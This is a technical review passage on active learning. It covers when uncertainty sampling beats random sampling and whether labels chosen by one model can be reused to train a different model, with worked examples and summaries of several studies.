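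These results are evidence against the idea that uncertainty sampling usually goes wrong, but the samples may still have missed some kinds of text. Within each of the eight collections, the classes were the same size, and every round added at least 600 labels, so the sampling was unlikely to miss a whole class. A sample can still miss part of a class even when the classes are well balanced. Separate runs can also agree with each other and all leave out the same group of texts, if every run is confidently wrong about that group. Prabhu and colleagues assumed that no new kinds of text would appear and left open whether the findings extend to other deep models.

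They also trained a larger language model, ULMFiT, on the texts that FastText had chosen. With 20% of one news collection, it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 95.0% using the whole collection. On an encyclopedia collection, 10% was enough to match the 99.2% accuracy reached with all the texts. The comparison was with full training sets, so it does not show whether a random 10% or 20% would have done as well.

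### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

With only a handful of labels per class, uncertain examples tend to be a poor choice. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a population that has an easy region and a hard one, each learned separately. If $p$ is the share of the easy region, and the learner has $m_1$ labels there and $m_2$ in the hard region, its error is

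$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2).$$

$E$ is a falling curve, and a small $\alpha$ means that labels in the hard region teach the learner less.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, use an example in which the regions are the same size, $E(x) = e^{-0.1x}$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. These settings give the following errors:

| Labels | Half in each region | Three quarters in the easy region | Three quarters in the hard region |
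|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 60% | 77% |
| 200 | 30% | 39% | 24% |

With 20 labels, those placed in the hard region have little effect, so the learner does best to put most of them in the easy region. With 200, the easy region needs only a few, and the rest are better used in the hard one. The region to favor switches at about 63 labels. At that point the best choice is an even split, which random sampling gives on average.

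For small labeling budgets, Hacohen and colleagues designed a method called TypiClust. It first learns a representation of the examples without using any labels, then groups them into as many clusters as there will be labeled examples. From each of the largest clusters with no labeled examples yet, it queries the example in the densest part. This sample is also skewed, but the skew comes from the distribution of the data rather than from a partly trained classifier's predictions.

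Tests of TypiClust used standard image collections, typically with one to ten new labels per class in each round. The established methods, including uncertainty sampling, did about as well as random choice or worse, and TypiClust did much better. The largest gain came when the final model also learned from the unlabelled images. With ten labels in total for a ten-class collection, that model reached 93.2% accuracy using TypiClust's selection, a 39.4% improvement on random selection. When many more labels were available, TypiClust did worse than the established methods.

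Uncertainty sampling can fail at low budgets even when the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all the labels of one collection and used its margins to choose examples for a new network. The results were even worse than with the unreliable estimates of a barely trained network. They guess that the poor estimates had helped by making the selection closer to random.

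What counts as a low budget varies by task, and the 2022 work did not settle how to recognise one. Hacohen and Weinshall's later method, SelectAL, tests which kind of example would currently help more and chooses its strategy to match. When they mixed typical or uncertain examples with random ones in two image collections, the shift from typical to uncertain examples being more helpful was usually quick, as their model predicts. A project that starts without labels might therefore begin with typical examples and switch to uncertain ones, although small groups far from the dense parts of the data could go unlabelled in the first phase.

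### Uncertainty far from the training data

Even at higher budgets, uncertainty sampling depends on the model being uncertain where it lacks labels. In the four-group example, the logistic model instead became more confident about group B, although it had no labels there.

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, examined this in materials science, where the models predict a number instead of a class. They removed all compounds containing fluorine from the training data, then let the model choose which fluorine compounds to learn from. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, a network trained without fluorine had a typical error of 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.09 on fluorine compounds. They used iron as a control because models trained without it still predict iron compounds well, with a typical error of 0.064.

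The basic measure of uncertainty was the disagreement among five networks trained from different random starting points. On the fluorine compounds, random selection matched or beat every uncertainty-based method until a fifth of the pool was in the training set. In predicting the band gap, an electronic property, no uncertainty-based method beat random selection on fluorine at all. For iron, some methods did better than random selection, but the difference was within the margin of error. Two kinds of model based on decision trees gave similar results for formation energy, so the problem was not confined to neural networks.

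Dale and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's stated uncertainty to match the size of its actual errors. They could calibrate only on familiar compounds, because the model's errors on the others were not yet known. The adjustment did not carry over reliably to fluorine and generally did not reduce the number of labels needed. One of the two methods only rescaled the uncertainties, which leaves their order largely unchanged, so the model queries mostly the same compounds.

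This is a harsh test because the learner started with no examples from the part of the population it had to learn, whereas a random seed would normally include some. But a missed region can put a learner in the same position by accident.

Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (Poole, Dervilis and colleagues, 2025), a study of damage detection on three laboratory bridges. Small weights attached to a bridge simulated damage, and a classifier tried to recognise them from the bridge's vibration frequencies. Each label represented an inspection. Across 100 repeats on each pair of bridges, the chosen labels raised the F1 score faster than the same number of random ones. When the classifier started with data from a similar bridge, it queried labels for only 10% to 12% of the observations in the two main tests.

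Two design choices protected this learner. Its classifier, a relevance vector machine, makes confident predictions only near its training examples, and far from them its predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. The learner also chose its queries at random, favoring examples it was uncertain about but giving every example some chance, so it could always query any region.

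The contrast with the fluorine result suggests that uncertainty sampling works better when the model's uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. But this isn't a controlled comparison. The bridge classifier used only two measurements per observation and already had examples of every type of damage from another bridge. Damage was also rare in the data, which puts random sampling at a disadvantage.

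### A live test in Thai, and recent benchmarks

Nearly all of these experiments are simulations, in which the correct labels already exist and the program reveals them on request. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Rostamizadeh and Kagy, 2019) reports a live test at Google. The task was to split Thai text into words, which Thai does not separate with spaces. Annotators labelled two sets of sentences over the same period, one drawn at random and the other chosen by a model.

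Rostamizadeh and Kagy found that several assumptions behind simulated evaluation largely failed in this setting, and propose guidelines for dealing with each problem. So savings measured in simulations may not carry over to a working project.

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, which are also simulations, have mixed results. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, margin sampling finished at 63.4% accuracy and random sampling at 61.9%. Margin sampling had reached 61.8% after three quarters of the labelling rounds, so it nearly matched random sampling's final accuracy with about a quarter fewer rounds. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, reached 64.6%.

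*probly* (2026) compares methods that try to separate uncertainty caused by a lack of training data from uncertainty caused by noise in the labels. In theory, a learner should query where data are lacking, since more labels cannot remove noise. But on tables of numerical data, no method beat plain margin sampling with a standard model, and most did not beat random sampling with that model. Scores that included both kinds of uncertainty did better than scores for missing data alone. The paper tentatively attributes this to high noise near decision boundaries, where labels are useful. That explanation fits Mussmann and Liang's account.

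Uncertainty sampling does less well on sound recordings of wildlife. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a comparison of seven strategies for labelling long environmental recordings, in which margin sampling was the only one that never beat the baseline. In the *BioDCASE* (2026) challenge, with a budget of 500 labels, the best of the organisers' baselines was CoreSet, which ignores uncertainty and picks examples that cover the data widely. It scored 0.460, averaged over the learning process, compared with 0.390 for random sampling.

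Many of these gaps are small compared with the noise in the random-sampling baseline. According to the biodiversity review, the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, and the review recommends repeated random runs as a minimum. These are easy to do in a simulation. In a live project, a random comparison sample costs as much to label as the chosen one, so most teams have to assume in advance that their strategy will work, as Lowell and colleagues describe.

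## Why labels chosen for one model can fail another

Nearly all the results so far come from self-selection, where the model that chooses the examples is also the one trained on them. *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning* (van Tulder, 2012) gives a reason most studies keep to this. In a simulation, a researcher who wants to try another model can rerun the selection. A live project pays for its labels once. If it then trains a different model on them (foreign selection), that model learns from a sample shaped by the first model's uncertainty.

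### How the two models come to differ

A team may pick the selector for its speed, but the application can limit which consumer the team can use. Hu, Mac Namee and Delany (2015), in *Active Learning for Text Classification with Reusability*, mention systems that must be able to explain their decisions, a requirement that doesn't apply to the selector.

*Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) points out that people have to build the selector at the start of annotation, when they know almost nothing about the data. They may need the finished labels to learn that another model suits the task better.

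In image recognition, one set of labels can outlast several models. *General Reusability* (Hahn, Huseljic et al., 2024) lists AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and ViT, four network designs that appeared in quick succession. A team that had used AlexNet to choose which images to label would have wanted to train the later networks on those labels too.

### Reusability as a comparison of expected errors

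Let $A_n$ be $n$ labels chosen with a given selector, $R_n$ a random sample of the same size, and $C(S)$ the rule that the consumer learns from a set of labels $S$. The chosen labels are reusable by that consumer if

$$E[\mathrm{err}(C(A_n))] \le E[\mathrm{err}(C(R_n))],$$

where $E$ is the average over many runs with different seeds and pools.

Tomanek's earlier definition, from a 2010 dissertation, compares one chosen sample with one random sample and requires the chosen one to do strictly better. van Tulder and Loog average over runs because a single comparison depends on luck, and their formal definition counts a tie as success. Whether the inequality holds depends on the selector, the consumer, the population and $n$, so a selector's choices can be reusable at 1,000 labels but not at 100.

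The baseline is a random sample, not the labels the consumer would have chosen for itself. Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, use a measure that brings in both:

$$\mathrm{REU} = \frac{\text{gain over random from the selector's labels}}{\text{gain over random from the consumer's own choices}} - 1.$$

Suppose a consumer reaches 80% accuracy with random labels, 84% with labels it chose itself and 81% with labels the selector chose. The measure is then $1/4 - 1 = -0.75$. The selector's labels are reusable, but switching models has removed three quarters of the benefit of active learning. As long as the consumer's own choices beat random ones, a value below $-1$ means the selector's labels are worse than random.

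### Four clusters and a selector that makes no mistake

van Tulder and Loog illustrate the problem with four clusters on a line, labelled +, −, + and − from left to right. The two in the middle hold 49% of the population each, and the two at the edges hold 1% each.

A linear selector has a single boundary. Its best rule places that boundary between the two large clusters and misclassifies both edge clusters, for an error of 2%. Any other placement misclassifies much more. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects points near the middle, where labels help to place the boundary. The selector ends with its best rule, which more labels from the edges would not have improved. In the earlier four-group example, by contrast, missing a region left the selector with a worse rule than it could have had.

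A more flexible consumer that can represent three boundaries could reach zero error. But it has to learn about the edge clusters from labels, and a random sample of $n$ labels misses a given edge cluster with probability $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 labels and 5% for 300.

Suppose the consumer classifies an edge cluster correctly if it has at least one label there, and incorrectly otherwise. Each missed cluster adds 1 percentage point to its error, so its average error with $n$ random labels is $2\% \times 0.99^n$. Suppose also that the active learner starts from ten random labels and then queries only near the middle. Then only those ten can give the consumer a label in an edge cluster.

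| Labels | Chance that a random sample misses a given edge cluster | Consumer's average error, random labels | Consumer's average error, chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.73% | 1.81% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.10% | 1.81% |

Even random samples of 100 points include both edge clusters only 40% of the time. Larger random samples include both more often, but choosing more points doesn't help until the selector reaches the edges. In a pool of 10,000, it would first work outwards through about 9,800 points.

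The calculation also overstates how well the chosen labels work. Most of them lie on the inner sides of the large clusters, so even a consumer that detects an edge cluster has little information about where to put the outer boundary. When van Tulder and Loog simulated this population with a selection method that uses importance weights, the flexible consumer still did worse with the chosen labels than with random ones, most clearly in small samples.

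### Why no selection suits every consumer

The example uses one selector and one consumer, but van Tulder and Loog argue that every active strategy fails some consumer. If one region's share of the chosen labels is larger than its share of the population, another region's must be smaller, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. Some consumer will need detail from the underrepresented region and would learn more from a random sample. Active learning saves labels by leaving out examples that don't affect the selector's result, but almost any example could matter to some other model.

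The size of the loss depends on how strongly the strategy avoids a region. Suppose each edge cluster makes up 1% of the data but gets only 0.1% of the labels. The chance that a given cluster has no labels is then 74% after 300 labels, and it takes about 3,000 labels to reduce this to 5%. Importance weights can correct the proportions on average, but they can't help with a region that has no labels.

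A consumer may not do worse overall if its boundary partly coincides with the selector's, because extra precision there can make up for missing detail elsewhere. Any disadvantage tends to shrink as the sample grows, provided every region has some chance of being queried, because even a neglected region eventually gets enough labels.

The argument wrongly assumes that fewer labels in a region always mean a larger error. The error also depends on how evenly the labels are spread. Suppose the line is divided into 100 stretches of equal population and one label is drawn at random from each. The sample then always contains one point from each edge cluster, so the flexible consumer has zero error under the assumption above, compared with 0.73% for ordinary random labels. Every region still keeps its expected share of labels. Van Tulder mentions that such methods might help with small samples, but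 does not count them as active learning. The impossibility argument is best read as covering strategies that move labels towards regions useful to the selector.

In 2012 van Tulder stated flatly that universal reusability does not exist. The 2022 version of the work calls it impossible in the abstract, but the closing discussion says only that the results suggest it is.

### When the consumer has rules that the selector lacks

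If no selection suits every consumer, perhaps some pairs of models are always safe. van Tulder and Loog look for conditions under which labels would be reusable on every population. They assume that each model picks the rule with the lowest error on its labels, and that active learning works for the selector itself. Write $\mathcal H_S$ and $\mathcal H_C$ for the hypothesis classes of the selector and the consumer, and $h_S^*$ for the selector's best rule. They argue that a guarantee requires both

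$$\mathcal H_C \subseteq \mathcal H_S \quad\text{and}\quad h_S^* \in \mathcal H_C.$$

The condition on the left requires that the selector can express every rule the consumer can. If the consumer can express additional rules, the labels were not chosen to help judge them. The best rule may be one of these, as in the plus-minus-plus-minus example.

The consumer can also fail when its best rule is the same as the selector's, because the chosen labels may not rule out a worse rule. Suppose the population is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the correct label is + from 5 upwards. The selector uses thresholds. The consumer predicts + on one interval and − elsewhere, and it picks the shortest interval that contains all the points labelled +. It can express the true rule, the interval from 5 to 10.

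If the selector gets ten random labels and then chooses 90 more near 5, the lower end of the consumer's stretch will be almost exactly right. The upper end will be at the highest + among the ten random labels. On average, 1/11 of the population, or 9%, lies above that point, and the consumer will wrongly label all of it −. With 100 random labels, it would mislabel about 1% at each end, for a total error of about 2%. A label at 9.5 doesn't help the selector, because every threshold that fits the other labels already gets it right, but it would rule out consumer stretches that end too early.

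This condition tends not to hold in the common practice of using a model that needs little compute to choose labels for one that needs more. The choosing model can usually express fewer rules, so its rules tend to be a subset of the other model's, while the condition requires the reverse.

### When the selector's best rule is out of the consumer's reach

Even if the selector can express every rule the consumer can, its best rule may be one the consumer cannot express. The chosen labels then contain enough evidence to show that this rule beats the others. The consumer has to choose among those others, but the labels may not show which of them is best, because finding the selector's best rule did not require ranking them.

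The earlier example with groups A, B, C and D shows how this can happen. The best threshold, between A and B, has 2.5% error, while a threshold at 5, in the middle of C, has 5%. Suppose the consumer can use only thresholds, while the selector can use several intervals and starts from 59 random labels that include every part of the true rule. The selector can then represent that rule exactly.

Two of its three boundaries lie in the empty gaps between groups. The third is inside C and has unlabelled points right next to it, so most of its next queries go there. With a pool of 10,000 points, it makes about 60 queries there before points near the other boundaries become equally attractive to query, and about half of those 60 are labelled −.

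These labels include around 30 − labels in the lower half of C but only about three + labels from B. A threshold model trained on them makes fewer mistakes on the labels with its threshold at 5, so it ends up with twice the error it could have had. A random sample of the same size, about 120 labels, would lead it to the better threshold roughly 80% of the time. The selector's queries were sensible for a model that could get both B and C right, but a threshold model has to get one of them wrong, and the wrong one appears larger in the labels. Importance weights would correct that ratio on average. Van Tulder and Loog assume such weights, so their argument depends instead on the lack of detail near the consumer's best rule.

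A team that needs a simple, explainable consumer could run into this when it lets a more powerful model choose the labels.

### Why meeting both conditions is not enough

When both conditions hold, the selector and the consumer have the same best rule. The selector may be more flexible, but the extra flexibility doesn't improve its best rule. Van Tulder and Loog remark that probably only very similar classifiers can meet both conditions.

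This condition still doesn't guarantee reusability, because the models reach their best rules only with unlimited labels. With a limited number, the selector learns intermediate rules, some of which the consumer may be unable to express. van Tulder and Loog therefore offer a stronger condition, that the consumer's class also contains every rule the selector would learn along the way, from either chosen or random labels. The consumer can then learn the same rules as the selector at each step, so it makes the same errors and benefits equally from active learning. They concede that this condition may not be very useful, since it comes close to requiring that the two models be the same.

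Even the stronger condition is enough only if the two models break ties in the same way. In the earlier example, the consumer uses the shortest stretch of + labels. If the selector can also use stretches but chooses a rule with a single boundary whenever one fits, it makes the same queries as before and learns the same thresholds. The two hypothesis classes are now identical, so the consumer can express every intermediate rule. It still ends at 9% error instead of 2%, because many rules fit the labels perfectly and the two models choose different ones.

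Neural networks raise the same difficulty, since many settings of a network's parameters can fit the same labels. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. One network chose which points to label and separated the classes almost perfectly. Other networks trained on those labels did much worse, although they performed well when they chose their own. They differed only slightly from the first network, in the size of the hidden layer, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Learning rate and weight decay affect which rules training is likely to find, not which rules a network can express. The example includes no comparison with labels for randomly selected points, so it doesn't establish that the chosen labels fail the test of reusability.

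### Where the argument is informal

Proving that a condition is necessary requires showing that every pair of models that violates it fails on at least one population. Van Tulder and Loog construct such a population for a linear selector and a more flexible consumer. They say that such problems are "likely" to exist in the general case, or that "there must be problems" where a random sample provides more information. These claims are plausible for most models, but they aren't a proof.

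The claim that these conditions are necessary is also too strong if read literally. A consumer whose class contains only one rule returns that rule whatever labels it receives, so its error is the same with chosen and random labels, and it can reuse every selection. That rule can lie outside the selector's class, or inside it without being the selector's best. In either case, one of the conditions fails, but the labels are still reusable on every population. A precise theorem would have to exclude consumers that learn nothing, and probably also some that learn very little.

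Van Tulder and Loog's argument about limited samples contains a more technical mistake. For a rule fixed in advance, the average error on random samples equals the error on the population, and the same holds for chosen samples with suitable importance weights. They apply this to rules that the models select from the data. But a model selects a rule because it fits those particular labels, so the rule usually has a lower error on them than on the population. For example, the shortest stretch fitted to 100 random labels makes no mistakes on them but has an error of about 2% on the population. So although the selector has the larger class and fits its labels at least as well, its true error may not be lower. The stronger condition doesn't need this step, because two models that learn exactly the same rule have equal errors.

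### A guarantee and a typical case

The conditions concern a guarantee, and one contrived population is enough to disprove it. Someone choosing a selector for a real project more often wants to know how likely the labels are to serve the next model, and an impossibility argument doesn't establish that likelihood.

In the plus-minus-plus-minus example, labels from the same selector can be better or worse than random labels for the same flexible consumer, depending on the sizes of the clusters. Suppose that the two large clusters meet without a gap. With 100 random labels, a model that puts its boundary halfway between the nearest − and + there misclassifies about 0.5% of the population on average, while with chosen labels it misclassifies almost none. If each edge cluster holds 0.01% of the population instead of 1%, ignoring both adds only 0.02 percentage points of error, and the flexible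 consumer does better with the chosen labels. Under the same assumptions as before, the two kinds of sample give equal error when each edge cluster holds about 0.6%. This fits Tomanek and Morik's conclusion that one cannot judge whether a selector suits a consumer without considering the learning problem.

van Tulder suggests looking for a probabilistic guarantee, for instance that a consumer will, with a stated probability, do not much worse than with random labels. As both versions of the work acknowledge, this would probably require strong assumptions about the data.

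Hahn and colleagues take an average over models. For a set $M$ of known consumers, they define general reusability as

$$\mathrm{GR} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left[\mathrm{perf}(m, A_n) - \mathrm{perf}(m, R_n)\right],$$

where perf is accuracy on a test set. They use this as an estimate of how useful the labels will be to models that don't exist yet. A positive average is compatible with failure for a particular model. If three consumers gain 3 points, gain 2 points and lose 2 points, the average is a gain of 1 point, and the third would still have been better off with random labels. The estimate also assumes that future models will resemble those in the set, which is less certain when a new design replaces an old one.

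Van Tulder proposes that teams who know in advance which models they will train use all of them to select one shared set of examples to label. This would take more labels than selecting for a single model, but possibly fewer than random sampling.

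## What experiments on reusing chosen labels found

The impossibility argument does not show how often chosen labels work poorly for a second model in practice. Researchers have tested this since 1994, nearly always in simulations. They let one model pick the examples, train a different model on them, and compare it with the same model trained on random examples. The results range from needing a tenth as many labels to losing nine percentage points of accuracy.

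### Two early studies

In *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* (1994), Lewis and Catlett reused Lewis and Gale's ten rare categories of newswire headlines. They wanted decision rules, which a database can run as ordinary search queries. C4.5, the program that learns such rules, would have needed over 40 gigabytes just to hold the training headlines, so they used a fast probabilistic classifier to choose which headlines to label. In nine of the ten categories, rules trained on 999 chosen headlines had a lower average error than rules trained on 10,000 almost entirely random ones. For headlines about bonds, the error was 0.064% with the chosen headlines and 0.076% with the larger set, while rejecting every headline would have given 0.115%.

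A selector can help a lot when categories are rare. The categories here each made up between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines, so 10,000 random headlines contained only about 7 to 49 members of a category. Members were so common in the chosen sample that rules trained on it tended to accept too many headlines. Lewis and Catlett corrected for this by setting C4.5 to weight a wrong acceptance five times as heavily as a wrong rejection. The chosen labels often needed some correction of this kind to keep their advantage.

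Ten years later, Baldridge and Osborne, in *Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation*, got much less encouraging results. Their models had to pick the right grammatical analysis of a sentence from an average of 58 candidates. They measured cost by the number of yes-or-no decisions an annotator makes on the way to the right analysis, plus one for a final check. For one of their consumers, the costs were:

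| Who chose the sentences | Cost of 65% accuracy | Cost of 70% | Cost of 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consumer itself | 1,160 | 2,530 | 4,780 |
| A closely related model | 1,660 | 3,760 | 6,840 |
| A weaker, less related model | 2,650 | 4,870 | 8,260 |
| Nobody (random choice) | 1,160 | 3,890 | 8,560 |

With the weaker model as selector, the consumer needed more than twice as much labeling effort as with random sentences to reach 65% accuracy, and saved only 4% at 73%. This is partly because models tend to be uncertain about sentences with many possible analyses, which take more decisions to label. When Baldridge and Osborne counted every sentence as equal effort, chosen sentences usually beat random ones even for a model that hadn't chosen them. However, sentences chosen by the two selectors least related to the consumer still did worse than random ones until the consumer reached 67% accuracy.

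They also found that, for each consumer, the disadvantage of using another model's choices was almost always larger when the two models ranked the candidate analyses less similarly. In practice, they noted, a team may have no way to measure this similarity before it has labels.

### A hundred pairings and a score

Tomanek and Morik tested label reuse among four kinds of model: naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and linear support vector machines. They used five public data sets, with between 1,700 and 13,000 examples each. Each model chose up to 150 examples from each data set, and all four then trained on each selection. This gave 12 cross-model pairings per data set, or 60 in total, each averaged over 20 runs.

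They scored each pairing with REU, the measure introduced earlier: the consumer's gain over random from the selector's labels, divided by its gain from its own choices, minus 1. Both gains are differences in the area under the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels. On these data sets the score covered the stretch from 50 to 150 labels. Suppose the consumer has these accuracies:

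| Labels | Random | Consumer's own choices | Selector's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 74% | 73% |
| 100 | 76% | 82% | 80% |
| 150 | 80% | 85% | 84% |

If straight lines connect the points, the average heights of the three curves are 75.5%, 80.75% and 79.25%. Dividing each area by the same width doesn't change the ratio, so

$$\mathrm{REU} = \frac{79.25 - 75.5}{80.75 - 75.5} - 1 = \frac{3.75}{5.25} - 1 \approx -0.29.$$

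The consumer keeps 71% of the benefit of active learning. A score above 0 would mean that the selector's labels suited the consumer better than labels the consumer chose itself.

The score becomes unstable when the consumer gains little from its own choices. If those choices raise its average accuracy by 0.5 points over random choice and the selector's labels lower it by 1 point, the score is −3, although the loss is small. If the consumer's own choices are worse than random, the scale no longer has its usual meaning. Hu and colleagues chose not to use REU for a similar reason, as it requires the consumer's own choices to be the best option and random choice the worst.

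Tomanek and Morik found a score below −1 in 15 of the 60 pairings, which means the labels were worse than randomly chosen ones. Eight of these pairings came from one data set of image segments, where the labels chosen by naive Bayes and by the support vector machine were worse than randomly chosen ones for every other model. The lowest score on that data set was −4.35.

In seven other pairings, the consumer performed better when trained on the selector's labels than on its own choices, and in an eighth the two tied to two decimal places. But the consumer was a decision tree in five of these eight pairings. Small changes in the data can alter a tree a great deal, so Tomanek and Morik used a committee of three trees to choose its examples, and uncertainty sampling for the other models. Those five results may be due as much to a weaker selection method for trees as to the quality of the selector's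 labels.

Results were better for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. Tomanek and Morik tried five models on two text collections, one about genes, and labelled whole sentences. Of the 40 cross-model pairings, 36 beat random choice, and only two of those had scores below −0.5. Six pairings beat the consumer's own choices. The four that did not beat random choice all had naive Bayes as the consumer on the gene texts.

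Tomanek and Morik then looked for something that would predict the score on the five general data sets. They tried three kinds of similarity:

- How similarly the two models ranked unlabelled examples by uncertainty. The correlation with the score ranged from −0.47 to 0.07 across the data sets.
- How similarly the two chosen samples were spread over the data. Here it ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.
- How similarly the consumer ranked the input features after training on each sample. This gave −0.38 to 0.46.

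These correlations are imprecise because each data set has only 12 cross-model pairings. Even so, similarity between models could not fully explain the scores, because it is the same in both directions while the scores can differ. On one data set, the score was 0.48 when the decision tree reused labels chosen by naive Bayes, and −2.13 when naive Bayes reused labels chosen by the tree.

Baldridge and Osborne's pattern may have been clearer because they looked at each consumer separately. Tomanek and Morik pooled consumers that differed in how much they gained from active learning, which could hide a similar pattern. The two studies also measured similarity differently, one by the models' answers and the other by their uncertainty.

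### Transfers between text classifiers

Hu and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a document by a vote among the five most similar labelled ones. They used seven collections of 1,000 to 2,000 documents, such as emails and newsgroup posts, with each collection split equally between two classes. The selectors started from ten documents and requested 500 labels. They measured performance by the area under the learning curve.

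In 17 of the 21 combinations of consumer and collection, the consumer did best when trained on labels it had chosen itself. Its own choices beat random ones in 19 of the 21 combinations, while another model's choices beat random ones in only 21 of 42 cases.

Most of the failures involved the nearest-neighbour classifier. Transfers between naive Bayes and the support vector machine did worse than random in 3 of 14 cases, compared with 18 of 28 when nearest neighbours either chose the examples or was trained on them. Hu and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on the examples around each new document, while the other two fit one rule to all the data. Examples that help place a single boundary may therefore be of little use to a nearest-neighbour classifier. The chosen sets also overlapped less when nearest neighbours was involved, on all but one collection.

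Hu and colleagues recommend the support vector machine as the selector when the consumer is not yet known. Its average rank was 2.02 out of four, ahead of naive Bayes at 2.24, nearest neighbours at 2.83 and random choice at 2.90. These averages include cases where a model chose for itself, which is where a selector tends to do best. The support vector machine keeps some advantage in transfers alone, where it beat random choice in 9 of 14 cases, while the other two selectors each did so in 6 of 14. But six of its nine successes were with naive Bayes as the consumer, and with nearest neighbours it beat random choice on only three of seven collections. It was also slow, taking over three hours to choose 500 posts from one collection, compared with about nine minutes for naive Bayes.

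For text classification, Lowell and colleagues used a support vector machine and two neural networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for informative short phrases, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The four collections contained film-review sentences, subjective and objective statements, questions sorted by topic, and product reviews. To choose examples, they tried entropy, a committee, and a method based on how much a network's answers vary when random parts of it are switched off. Every selector started from the same random 2.5% of the pool. They recorded accuracy when 10% and 20% of the pool had labels, averaged over ten runs.

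Models trained on labels they had chosen themselves beat random sampling in 60.9% of results, compared with 37.5% for models trained on labels chosen by another model. At least one method beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, collection and training-set size, but a real project has to choose its method before knowing which will work.

Most losses were small. Among the transfers that used entropy, those that did worse than random selection typically lost about one percentage point. For example, an LSTM trained on film-review sentences chosen by the support vector machine reached 62.0% accuracy with 10% of the pool, compared with 63.0% for randomly chosen sentences. With 20% of the pool, the gap was larger, at 65.1% compared with 67.2%.

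The worst loss came from product reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs. A CNN trained on 20% of the pool reached 65.2% accuracy when the committee chose the reviews and 74.1% when they were chosen at random. Always guessing the larger class would have given about 64%. The LSTM also did worse with the committee's reviews than with random ones, though by less (65.4% against 68.0%), so transfer was not the only problem.

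The LSTM was by far the least successful consumer. In the entropy results, it beat random sampling in 2 of 16 transfers, while the other two models did so in 18 of 32. The labels it chose for itself beat random ones in only four of eight cases. The overall figure of 37.5% is therefore a poor estimate for some consumers.

Named-entity recognition again gave better results. Lowell and colleagues tested two models on two collections and made eight comparisons using entropy-style selection. Training on transferred labels gave better results than training on random ones in seven of these and equal results in the other. The gains were modest. In one of the larger ones, a statistical model trained on sentences chosen by a neural network had an F1 score of 75.4, compared with 73.8 when trained on random sentences.

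### Pretrained language models

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*. These models learn about language from large amounts of unlabelled text before they are trained on any labels for the task. All three have the same basic design and between 110 and 125 million parameters, but they differ in the text or the training task used for pretraining.

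The experiment covered four text collections, three ways of choosing examples, and six ordered pairs of different models, for a total of 72 transfers. Entropy selects examples by uncertainty alone, core-set by variety alone, and BADGE by both. Each transfer started from 20 different seeds and added 50 labels at a time, up to 1,500. Jelenić and colleagues called a transfer positive if the area under the consumer's F1 curve was significantly larger than with labels for randomly chosen examples, negative if it was significantly smaller, and neutral otherwise.

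| What they measured | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole learning curve | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Curve without the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |
| F1 score at 1,500 labels | 50 | 18 | 4 |

Most of the harm therefore came early. When the same model selected the labels and trained on them, 25 of 36 cases were positive over the whole curve, and 33 were positive when the first 500 labels were excluded. This means some of the early weakness came from the selection methods rather than from the transfer to another model.

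The three methods' results differed widely over the whole curve. BADGE had 20 positive and 2 negative transfers out of 24, while entropy had 10 positive and 11 negative. Without the first 500 labels, BADGE had 21 positive transfers and entropy had 19.

To explain this, Jelenić and colleagues compared what the selector chose in each round with what the consumer would have chosen for itself. They call the difference acquisition sequence mismatch (ASM):

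$$\mathrm{ASM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|B_t|}\, \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{|B_t|} d\big(a_{t,i},\, b_{t,\pi(i)}\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $|B_t|$ is the number of texts chosen in round $t$. The selector's texts are $a_{t,i}$, the consumer's own choices are $b_{t,i}$, and $d$ is a distance between two texts based on the average meaning of their words. Each $\pi$ pairs the texts in the two batches, and the formula uses the pairing with the smallest total distance.

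Suppose each model chooses two texts in a round. The selector's first text is at distance 0.1 from the consumer's first and 0.6 from its second. The selector's second text is at distance 0.4 from the consumer's first and 0.3 from its second. Pairing first with first and second with second gives a total distance of 0.4, while the other pairing gives 1.0. The mismatch for the round uses the smaller total, divided by the number of pairs, so it is 0.4/2 = 0.2. ASM is the average mismatch over all rounds. Two models can have a low ASM without choosing any of the same texts, as long as the texts they choose are similar.

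Higher mismatch went with worse transfer on all four collections, but the rank correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.38. Even at the strongest correlation, mismatch accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in rank (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The measure is also hard to use in advance, because a team would have to run active learning with the consumer as well, and pay for those labels, to find out what it would have chosen.

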